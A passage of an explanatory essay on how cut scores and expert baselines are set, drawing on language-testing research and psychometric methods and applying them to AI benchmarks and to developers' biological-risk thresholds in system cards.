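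Sixteen students are far too few to estimate error rates, and a student can fail for reasons unrelated to Dutch. Around 60% of all students in Flanders fail their exams at the end of the first year, so the unsuccessful students are weak evidence that the tests let in people with poor Dutch. The successful students who had failed a test are better evidence against the cut score, since they managed without the score that the universities call necessary. Deygers and colleagues conclude that even a few such cases make the policy unjust. This standard is demanding, because any cut score will wrongly fail someone. But the universities use this one to exclude people, so they should show that such mistakes are rare, and they had no data.

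The language problem is clearer in the interviews. Most of the students felt unprepared for lectures, and when one was asked whether she really understood nothing, she replied, "Seriously. Nothing." At least three translated their entire course materials. In April, fifteen students repeated a writing task and a speaking task from the STRT, and their results had not improved significantly. Several felt they understood lectures better by then, but those tasks hardly measure lecture comprehension.

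The researchers also asked 24 university staff, in six groups, to set minimum levels with a procedure resembling the bookmark method. The staff ranked samples of Dutch by difficulty and decided which ones a new student should manage. For reading, they required a C1 text. For listening, they required a C2 radio talk on mathematics but not a C2 philosophy lecture. They thought speaking mattered least. No group listed giving a presentation as an important skill, though both tests require one.

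The staff may have asked for too much, as people who know a subject well often do, and even some Flemish school leavers fail the ITNA. Raising the level would also exclude more students who could cope. Deygers reports that a B2 requirement wrongly admitted 41% of students and wrongly excluded 6%, while C1 would wrongly admit 21% and exclude 42%. If these are shares of all the students, C1 is the better choice only if one considers a wrongful admission more than 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. Deygers and colleagues suggest a separate requirement for each skill, which would avoid demanding C1 speech from students who mostly listen.

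### What a claim of expert level should publish

A developer who announces that a model has reached expert level is in much the same position as the Flemish universities. The label sounds precise, but readers can't judge it without knowing where the cut score came from. For the contract-law benchmark and its more modest label, the developer could publish the following.

| To publish | On the contract-law benchmark |
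|---|---|
| Performance standard | What a lawyer who is only just competent can and can't do, and the study of real contract work behind that description |
| Panel | Twelve lawyers who supervise new colleagues, with their specialities, how the developer found them and any ties to the developer |
| Method | Angoff with two rounds, including every judge's ratings from both |
| Error | A standard error of 2.3 points, the result from a second panel, and the share of lawyers who would get a different result on another version |
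| Second method | Contrasting groups, giving 60 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 67 if a false pass is four times as bad |

Without the performance standard, readers can't tell whether the questions cover the work. Details about the panel let them look for shared biases, and the ratings let them recalculate the cut score. The second method should use different judges so that the two results are independent.

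If the two methods produce different cut scores, someone has to choose. Cizek stresses that a panel only recommends a cut score, which a responsible body then accepts, adjusts or rejects. Licensing boards have that authority, but a benchmark developer would be choosing the pass mark for its own product. The developer could hand the decision to an outside body or commit to a rule before testing the model.

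The Hofstee method provides such a rule. Each judge states the lowest and highest cut scores they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. Suppose the average limits are 55 and 70 points for the cut score, and 5% and 30% of practising lawyers for the failure rate. The organisers plot failure rate against cut score and draw a straight line from 70 points and 5% to 55 points and 30%. They set the cut score where this line crosses the curve of lawyers' actual failure rates, here at about 61 points, with 19% failing. Sometimes the line doesn't cross the curve, and the method gives no cut score.

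The developer must also allow for error when comparing the model's score with the cut score. On 100 questions, a score of 73 has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Combined with the panel's 2.3, this gives a 95% margin of about ±10 points for the difference between the model's score and the cut score. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because the judges rated the same questions that the model answered, and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. The model is 11 points above the Angoff cut score of 62, so its pass is unlikely to be due to chance. It is only six points above 67, so a developer who considers a false pass four times as bad as a false fail should report that the result is too close to call.

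## Whether a cut score set on people means the same for a model

The contract-law developer now has a cut score of 62 from the Angoff panel and a model that scored 73. A press release would probably reason like this:

1. Lawyers who score at least 62 on the benchmark are competent at contract work.
2. The model scored 73.
3. Therefore, the model is competent at contract work.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is only about lawyers. The argument also needs the premise that a model scoring 62 has the same other abilities as a lawyer scoring 62. A lawyer who can tell whether an email is a counter-offer can almost certainly also read the date on it and notice that an attachment is missing. The benchmark has no questions about such things, because every lawyer would get them right. The panel could safely leave them out when the test takers were lawyers, but a model may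 lack these abilities.

The extra premise matters less when the questions are a fair sample of the job. In Popham's example, a pupil who spells 90% of a representative sample of words from a list has mastered about 90% of the list, and the same would be true of a computer program. If a law firm picked 100 of its clients' questions at random and the model answered 73 acceptably, the firm could expect about 73% on similar questions next month, however little the model resembles a lawyer. But developers usually treat short questions as evidence about other work, such as drafting and advising. That inference relies on links between abilities that researchers have observed in people.

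Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Under the usual theory, which comes from tests of people, a test taker's mistakes are luck and average out over many questions. They cite evidence that models' answers also change systematically with the wording and layout of a question. If all 100 contract-law questions have a layout that happens to suit the model, adding more questions with that layout will not remove the advantage. Some of the evidence comes from models several years old, so the effect may be smaller in current ones.

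### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the property that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. For a single item, it requires that a person and a model with the same ability θ have the same chance of success:

P(correct | θ, person) = P(correct | θ, model)

An item that breaks this rule shows what testing specialists call differential item functioning. The effect is uniform if the item favours the same group at every level of ability, and nonuniform if the advantage depends on ability. A gap between the groups' average scores doesn't break the rule, because one group may be more able.

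Analysts look for differential item functioning by comparing test takers from the two groups who have similar total scores. Suppose, among those who scored between 70 and 75 on the contract-law benchmark, 80% of the lawyers and 50% of the models spotted the counter-offer in the small print of an order form. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for lawyers and 1 to 1 for models, so the odds ratio is 4. In the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, analysts calculate this ratio for every score range and combine the results. A combined ratio close to 1 suggests that the item works the same way for both groups.

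The procedure can only find items that are unusually easy or hard for one group compared with the rest of the test. If a model had memorised the answers to all 100 questions, the whole test would be easier for it, and this would look like high ability in the analysis.

### The same score from opposite answers

The five contract-law questions from the bookmark example have Rasch difficulties of −1.5, −0.8, 0, 0.6 and 1.5. Suppose a lawyer answers only the three easiest correctly and a model answers only the three hardest correctly. Both score 3, which is a pass if the developer rounds the Angoff panel's 3.1 to the nearest whole number.

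Under the Rasch model, the chance of a whole set of answers is the product of the chances for the separate items. When two sets have the same total score, the test taker's ability cancels out of the comparison, and only the difficulties of the correctly answered items matter. Those difficulties add up to −2.3 for the lawyer and 2.1 for the model. The lawyer's answers are therefore

e^(2.1 − (−2.3)) = e^4.4 ≈ 81

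times as likely as the model's. Of all the people who score 3 on these questions, about 42% would get exactly the three easiest right, and only about one in 200 would get exactly the three hardest right.

The Rasch model still assigns both test takers the same ability, about 0.47, because it uses only their total scores. Someone with that ability has a predicted 95% chance of correctly answering a much easier question, with a difficulty of −2.5. That prediction is reasonable for the lawyer, who answered the easiest questions on the test correctly. The AI model got the first two questions wrong, even though the same ability estimate implies an 88% chance of answering the first correctly and a 78% chance for the second. The 95% figure is therefore not trustworthy for the AI model, which matters because many of the questions in a lawyer's working day are that easy.

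One person in 200 is not impossibly rare, and on five questions the model's answers could be due to chance. But they are a good reason to test the model on more easy questions before deciding what its score means.

### Learners who take native speakers' tests

Language testers met the same problem when they gave one group a test designed for another. When Angoff and Sharon gave TOEFL to American students, they found an item-by-group interaction, meaning that the gap between the Americans and the foreign applicants varied from item to item. Some variation is unavoidable on an easy test, because a group already close to 100% can't increase its lead much. But this ceiling can't explain why 17 of the 270 items were no easier for the Americans. Because only 71 Americans took the test, chance may account for a few of those items.

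Vermeiren and Brysbaert (2023), in *How useful are native language tests for research*, gave English tests written for native-speaking students to 205 psychology students in Ghent. Their first language was Dutch, and their English was typically at B2 or C1. They knew fewer words than the native speakers and read more slowly, at 147 words a minute compared with a usual 220 to 260. But they understood the texts as well as the native speakers did on three of the four reading tests, and did worse only on the fourth, which had a tight time limit.

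The vocabulary tests also worked differently in the two groups. Two were hard enough to separate native-speaking students, and those with higher scores tended to have better reading comprehension. This link was much weaker among the Ghent students. A third vocabulary test, too easy for native speakers, better predicted the Ghent students' reading comprehension. Their scores on the two hard tests correlated with their scores on a test of recognising English-language authors, which suggests that high scores on the hard tests partly reflected an interest in English culture.

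Native speakers learn everyday words in childhood and academic words later, so a native speaker who knows "polynomial" almost certainly knows "thimble". A learner may have met "polynomial" in a textbook but never come across "thimble". Earlier research that Vermeiren and Brysbaert cited found particularly large gaps between learners and native speakers for words about animals, tools, flowers and fabrics, and much smaller gaps for words about science.

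The reading tests were not very reliable, which weakens any correlation with them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the easier vocabulary test predicted the same reading scores better. The texts were also fairly simple, and a large vocabulary might help more with difficult ones.

A cut score set on one group can be too strict for another, as well as too lenient. Suppose a university found that native speakers who score above 35 out of 50 on a hard vocabulary test can understand its textbooks. If it applied the same cut score to students like those in Ghent, it would turn away many who can also understand the textbooks.

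### Do people and models find the same items hard?

A cut score set on people is more likely to mean the same for a model if the items that people find hard are also hard for the model. The language models in Kassab's study could estimate fairly well which exam questions students would miss, but that doesn't mean the same questions were hard for the models. A model may correctly predict that students will miss a question and still answer it easily.

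*FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about moving objects, offers some evidence that the same kinds of questions are hard for people and models. People answered 87.2% of relation questions correctly, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of threshold questions, such as how many objects are near something. GPT-6 Astra's score also fell, from 94.2% to 85.6%. But its lead over people was about twice as large on the threshold questions, and *FlowBench* concludes that people and models have different strengths.

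Percentages are misleading here because scores near 100% leave less room for a lead. The results look different on the Rasch scale, which converts each percentage P to ln(P/(1 − P)).

| | Relations | Thresholds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.92 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.79 | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.14 | 1.42 | 0.72 |

The threshold questions were harder by the same amount for GPT-6 Astra as for people, as measurement invariance would predict. The increase in difficulty was smaller for Claude Fable 5.1. This is only a rough check, because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, and averages can match even when results on individual items differ.

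*CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on experiments from 100 research papers, on subjects from moral judgement to physical reasoning. The same model's answers could match people's almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly better than chance in another, sometimes within a single paper. Stronger models were not less like people overall. Many of the experiments have no correct answer, so they measure how people and models respond more than which items they find hard. But if the match can change so much between two experiments on one subject, the contract-law developer can't rely on evidence from somebody else's law test.

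### Humanity's First Exam

Some benchmark makers look for questions that are easy for people and hard for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 such questions, written at Google. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

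The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and passed 85.8% of the families on average. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The leading models' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of these families of simple tasks.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so part of that share reflects the number of visual questions. But a model was still at least about twice as likely to answer wrongly when a question had an image as when it had only text. A contract-law benchmark made of typed questions would not reveal this weakness, and a law firm might discover it when a client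 sends a photograph of a signed page.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the developers kept only original questions that at least three of four human raters answered correctly. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' 96% to 98%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models' scores also cover the variants.

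No one has published a human figure to compare with the 85.8%. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in only 21% of the families. Real people would probably do much better, because their mistakes cluster too, but only testing them would show whether they are more consistent than the models.

Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting exam can't measure how common they are in everyday use. For the best models, failures on easy questions now seem occasional, so the model that missed both of the easiest contract-law questions is an extreme case. Other gaps of this kind have been closing. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 text questions that rely on everyday reasoning, has a human baseline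 of 83.7% from nine people. Its makers have crossed out their website's statement that people outperform every model tested.

### What a developer can check, and at what cost

The contract-law developer can start by comparing the model's answers with those of lawyers who have the same total. Suppose the benchmark has 20 questions at each of the five difficulties in the earlier example. The Rasch model gives how many questions a lawyer with a total of 73 should get right at each difficulty, and the last column shows how many an AI model with the same total might get right.

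| 20 questions at each level | Expected for a lawyer who scores 73 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 18.7 | 15 |
| Second | 17.6 | 14 |
| Third | 15.3 | 15 |
| Fourth | 12.9 | 15 |
| Hardest | 8.5 | 14 |

Fewer than one in a hundred such lawyers would miss five of the easiest questions. If a model does, the developer should read those five questions and should not call the model competent until the cause is clear. The cause may be as trivial as the answer format.

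The comparison takes an afternoon, but it requires the lawyers' answers. The 20,000 answers suggested for the bookmark method would cost about $67,000 if each took two minutes and lawyers charged a hypothetical $100 an hour. The developer can reuse the answers for every later model. Item-by-item results for models are much easier to get. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab has published them for 19 models on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, although only 39% of the possible model-question pairs have a result.

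A normal pattern on the questions asked is weak evidence about the ones left out. The developer can partly address this by adding 50 questions that any lawyer would get right, such as finding the delivery date in a scanned letter, and having a few dozen lawyers confirm that they are easy. This is probably the most useful check for the effort, because it directly tests abilities that the panel took for granted.

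Requiring consistency means generating 1,600 model answers instead of 100, which costs little. But a lawyer would have to write three new variants of each question, which at half an hour per variant would take 150 hours and cost $15,000. The old cut score would also no longer apply. Lawyers needed 62 single correct answers, so requiring the model to answer all four variants correctly for 62 questions would be a stricter standard. A lawyer with an independent 90% chance on each variant gets all four right only 66% of the time, so the panel would have to estimate the borderline lawyer's chance of answering all four correctly.

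A total score can also hide one very weak ability. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that models' accuracy at counting stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as their overall scores rose. A separate cut score for each ability would show this weakness, but the score on each ability would be less precise because it would be based on fewer questions. With 25 questions on a topic, a score of 73% has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 4.4 on the whole benchmark. Matching the whole benchmark's precision on each of the four contract-law topics would take 400 questions in total.

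Competent people can also fail when each topic has its own cut score. The three specialists who each scored 70 on the hypothetical benchmark would all fail if they needed 16 out of 25 on every topic, because each is weak outside their field. A panel could instead keep the main cut score for the total and set a low minimum for each topic, covering only the mistakes that no competent lawyer would make.

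Testing the model on real work avoids most of the problem, because nobody has to infer how well it does the work from its answers to test questions. Performance on the two can differ widely. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. Models released since may do better, and the figure is hard to interpret without the scores of people who do those jobs.

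For the contract-law benchmark, forty lawyers and the model could each complete ten past assignments, and partners could grade the results without knowing who wrote them. At three hours an assignment, the lawyers' time would cost $120,000, excluding the partners' pay. The developer could then check whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the work equally well for the lawyers and the model, much as Vermeiren and Brysbaert did with vocabulary and reading. If lawyers who score about 73 earn an average grade of 7 out of 10 and the model earns 5, the cut score of 62 is too lenient for that model. Before setting a separate cut score for models in general, the developer would want to test a dozen, preferably from different companies.

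## How AI developers and public bodies set expert-level thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare models with people to help decide what safeguards a model needs, a more serious purpose than the contract-law developer's, which is to decide what to put in a press release. They publish the results in system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and risks. For some tests, the developer names a score at which it becomes concerned, and this is a cut score.

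### Expert scores as warning levels

In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The company thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory skills, so four of its tests cover these, especially troubleshooting. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), each test has an "indicative threshold" taken from experts' performance. Anthropic uses one of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), but with a lower threshold.

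| Test | Threshold | Human score behind it | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (OpenAI) | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (Anthropic) | 22.1% | Average of the virologists | 58% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (OpenAI) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% |
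| Tacit knowledge (OpenAI) | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% |

The thresholds are norm-referenced, but the "High" level describes what a model can do for a novice. OpenAI gives no reason in its biology section why the 80th percentile of experts should mark that level. A novice might gain a great deal from a model that troubleshoots only as well as an average expert. To connect the threshold to the level, OpenAI could describe a model that only just gives meaningful help and ask a panel to estimate how it would do on each question, as Angoff judges do for a borderline test-taker.

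A licensing board that fears passing incompetent people sets a high cut score, but a low threshold is more cautious when testing models for a dangerous ability, because the worst mistake is to overlook a model that has it. Anthropic's use of the average is therefore more cautious than OpenAI's use of the 80th percentile. A model that scored 25% on the virology test would have reached Anthropic's threshold and missed OpenAI's. Today's leading models score so far above both thresholds that the difference no longer affects the result.

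OpenAI's fourth threshold, 80%, is the score earned by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Voting in this way usually produces a higher score than a typical expert would earn alone. OpenAI doesn't state how many experts voted.

Whether Astra passed this test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The model scored 63.3% on 60 questions, or 38 correct answers. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%, or 54 answers, so the model must have refused about 16 questions. Excluding those gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI uses the 90% figure, which is reasonable for a safety test because someone might find a way around the refusals, but it makes the result an upper limit on what the model knows.

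Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted this way, and OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution. OpenAI did not say whether exceeding two would have been enough. It also thinks two of the tests may be saturated, meaning scores have stopped rising because the tests have little left to measure, and it may retire them.

### How far another panel could move the threshold

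The 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores is roughly the third-best score, so one or two people largely determine it. If OpenAI drew 12 scientists at random, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none were in the top fifth of the population, in which case the threshold would almost certainly be too low.

For scores that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the 80th percentile in a sample of n people is roughly

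1.43 × σ/√n

This is 43% larger than the standard error of the average. Comparing two panels of the same size requires multiplying the 80th percentile's standard error by √2, because both panels vary. OpenAI doesn't publish the standard deviations, so the following ranges use two plausible values. Another panel's 80th percentile would fall within the range for the correct value about 95% of the time.

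| Test | Experts | Threshold | Range if σ is 10 points | Range if σ is 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 | 31% | 24% to 38% | 21% to 41% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 | 54% | 45% to 63% | 40% to 68% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 25% to 48% | 19% to 54% |

The formula is only approximate for such small panels, but another panel could have reversed two of Astra's four results. Its 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench is just above the first range and inside the second. Its 41.4% on ProtocolQA is below the first range and inside the second. Counting refusals as correct raises the ProtocolQA score to 45.4%, which is inside both ranges. Only the virology result would hold under either range.

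OpenAI could fix much of this with little effort by comparing Astra with the experts' average, which varies less between panels, or by publishing the threshold with its margin of error. For a safety test, OpenAI could then act once a model's score reached the lower end of that margin.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test taker earns a point only by selecting every true statement and no false ones. The baseline comes from 36 virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions tailored to their own areas of expertise. They averaged 22.1%.

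This matching makes the human score higher than it would be if every virologist had taken the whole test. The 22.1% measures how well specialists do within their specialities, much like the contract-law score assembled from three specialists. It's a fair comparison for someone who could otherwise ask the right specialist. But a model that scores 22.1% on all 322 questions probably knows more virology than any one expert who scored 22.1% on a selection of them.

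Matching also means that each expert answered only some of the questions, so luck affects individual scores more. If each answered 15 questions, and all 36 experts were equally able, with a 22.1% chance of getting any question right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.221 × 0.779/15), or 10.7 points. The 80th percentile would then be about 31%, which is OpenAI's threshold, even though the experts scoring above it would be no more able than the rest. Results for each expert on each question would show how much of the actual spread in scores comes from ability.

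The 31% threshold is rounded from the published figure of 30.8%, which was the 78th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called 31% a "conservative estimate" of the 80th percentile. That is fair, since the 80th percentile is probably a little higher and a lower threshold is more cautious. The same card described 350 questions and the Astra card describes 322, yet both use the 31% threshold. If OpenAI did change the questions, it should have recalculated the threshold.

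The percentile has become less important as models have improved. SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, found that an early version of an OpenAI model scored 52.0%, higher than all 36 experts who had taken the test. Once a model outscores all of them, their scores can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

### When the human and the model took different tests

Human scores are also easy to misuse when a test exists in several formats. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in spring 2025. OpenAI had tested o3 on an easier version of the virology questions, which asked for a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later required the complete set of true statements, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%,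 so the easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1.

In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results for six tests. Gemini scored above the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison with experts makes its abilities look more worrying than its modest gain over its predecessor did.

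Reed and colleagues note that the comparison on the virology questions was unfair to the experts because the experts had taken the harder version, which required the complete set of correct statements rather than a single right answer. If a question has five statements, a blind guess finds the single right answer 20% of the time, close to the experts' 22.1%, but finds the complete set only about 3% of the time (1 in 2⁵). Google would have had to test people and Gemini on the same version before a human score could serve as a threshold.

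### Thresholds that come from experts' opinions

The new tests for OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", have no human scores. In one, a model predicts how small changes to a protein affect its function, and the score is the share of the variation in real measurements that the predictions explain. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and admits that setting it was difficult.

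Asking experts how much is enough is a step towards standard setting, and 14 is a reasonable number of judges. But OpenAI hasn't published the questions it asked them, their individual answers or how much they disagreed. If half of them said 0.40 and half said 0.80, the average would be 0.60, and Astra would already have reached the level that half the panel considered critical. OpenAI's staff, who have an interest in the result, also took part in the decision.

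OpenAI did explain its threshold for an older test of protein binding. It surveyed 20 experts and set the threshold at a 30% success rate, reasoning that biological projects have many steps and that errors add up. A project with four steps, each with a 30% chance of success, would succeed less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). This argument bases the threshold on what the ability would allow someone to do, unlike the 80th-percentile threshold. But it could also support a threshold well above 30%, so readers would still need to see what the experts said.

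Two developers can set very different thresholds for much the same ability. OpenAI and Anthropic each worked with Dyno Therapeutics on tests of how well models predict which variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Anthropic's threshold is the score of a free protein-prediction program, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded it. On OpenAI's version, the same program scores 0.288, but the threshold is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, so it fell short of OpenAI's threshold but would have passed easily under Anthropic's rule. The tests differ in their scoring and in the data the models receive, so scores on one can't be compared directly with scores on the other.

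Anthropic mainly asks whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists that a dangerous project would otherwise need. To answer this, it relies mostly on experts who work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search, and a 4 means it offered insights that few experts could provide. No expert gave Mythos 5.1 a 4. This method is closer to standard setting than a percentile is, because the levels have descriptions and the experts judge real work.

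The experts disagreed widely, though. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. Their average is 2 with a standard error of 1, and with only three judges the 95% confidence interval covers the whole scale. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but notes that the ratings behind it may have come from fewer than ten experts.

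The reviewers also question an RNA sequence design test, for which Anthropic has the largest human baseline in these system cards. Dyno has given the test to 57 people from the American job market since 2018. Anthropic considers a model's ability notable if its average score beats the 75th percentile of these people, and sets a second threshold at the best human score. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers price a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that people received two to ten times the resources the model did, but at their prices the ratio is six to fifteen, before counting the cost of the model's hardware. More computing might have raised the model's score, so narrowly missing a threshold under these conditions would be weak evidence of safety.

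### What the STREAM standard requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report most of the missing details. A system card can receive minimum or full credit for each requirement.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many, their fields, and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
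| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question |

For the TroubleshootingBench baseline, OpenAI reports only the number of experts, that they had PhDs, and that it used the 80th percentile of their scores. To earn full credit under STREAM, it would have to add the experts' fields, recruitment, time, pay and spread of scores, and explain its choice of percentile, which would take a few sentences. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an older checklist, has 46 criteria for a good benchmark, including that it provide a human performance level. STREAM is more useful because a developer can't satisfy it with an unexplained number.

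Under STREAM, a developer may omit a human baseline if testing people is infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or if their scores would be uninformative, for instance because weaker models already score far above experts. The developer must then offer another comparison, such as with a more capable model that is already available, although a series of such comparisons could gradually raise the accepted level of danger.

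Another option is a Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's responses. STREAM illustrates this with a hypothetical panel of eight biosecurity experts, who agree after three rounds that scores of 45% to 65% are moderately concerning and higher scores are very concerning. The process resembles a modified Angoff panel, except that the experts judge the total score directly. The 65% threshold would be easier to defend if the experts had first described what a model at that level could do and then rated each question.

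The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for thoroughly describing a poor panel, though readers could then see that the panel was poor. Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, found that none of the three 2025 reports specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. If a report doesn't specify this, the developer can move a threshold after seeing a model's score, and nobody outside will know.

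### Comparing finished work

Tests of paid work compare a model's work with a professional's instead of setting a cut score on questions. OpenAI introduced one such test, covering 44 occupations, in *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025). An experienced professional and a model each complete the same task, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Other professionals from the occupation then compare the two results without knowing which is which. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

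When the benchmark appeared in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. Because ties count toward this score, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%, though many readers take 50% as the point of equality. If graders call 20% of comparisons ties, an equally good model would win 40% and lose 40%, for a score of 60%. A model that scored 50% would win 30% and lose 50%. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would keep readers from mistaking 50% for equality.

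The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at launch met this standard on six projects (2.5%). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the 41.3% is about six percentage points.

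A score of 100% on this index would not mean "equal to a freelancer" either, because the AI is compared only with completed work that someone was paid for. Jobs that freelancers abandoned or did badly are missing, much as METR leaves failed attempts out of its task times. A second freelancer given the same 240 projects would surely fall short of the first on some of them. If the second freelancer matched the first on 75%, a score of 41.3% would be a little over half of the human level. The index has no human baseline, but hiring freelancers to repeat even fifty of the projects would provide one.

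### The OECD's expert ratings

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has used a procedure that closely resembles an Angoff panel. In 2021, for *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), it asked 11 computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer each question in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults' reading and everyday arithmetic. It asked them to imagine a team with a year and up to a million dollars to adapt existing technology. They rated the questions alone, discussed them and could then change their ratings.

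Going by the experts' majority opinion on each question, AI could answer about 80% of the reading questions and two thirds of the arithmetic ones. In 2016, an earlier panel of 11 had put the reading figure at about 55%. Eleven judges would be enough for an Angoff panel, but counting majorities hides disagreement, because a six-to-five split counts the same as a unanimous judgment.

The OECD's raters disagreed most about arithmetic. Some pictured a separate program for each type of question, while others pictured one system that could handle them all. The OECD later added four specialists in mathematical reasoning to the arithmetic panel, but adding judges only makes the average rating more stable and doesn't settle which kind of system they are rating. The solution, as on an Angoff panel, is to agree on a description of that system before rating anything.

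The 2021 panel also predicted that AI would be able to answer all the questions in both parts by 2026. That looks about right for text questions, since leading models can solve research problems in theoretical physics, but less certain for questions with charts and pictures, where these models still occasionally make mistakes that few people would make. The OECD can check the prediction by giving the survey to current models. An Angoff panel can't check its predictions so directly, because they are about how an imaginary borderline person would answer.

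In 2025, *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* instead presented nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and vision. More than 50 experts helped develop them. Each scale has five levels described in words, and the fifth represents human-equivalent ability. The OECD placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on most scales.

Like the CEFR, the indicators provide performance standards without cut scores. A minister can understand level 3 in language without knowing any benchmark, and a critic can dispute its description. But two experts who agree on the description may still place the same model at different levels, and only a standard-setting study would show how often this happens. The top level also has the same weakness as the "well-educated adult" standard, since many people would fall short of it on creativity or problem solving.
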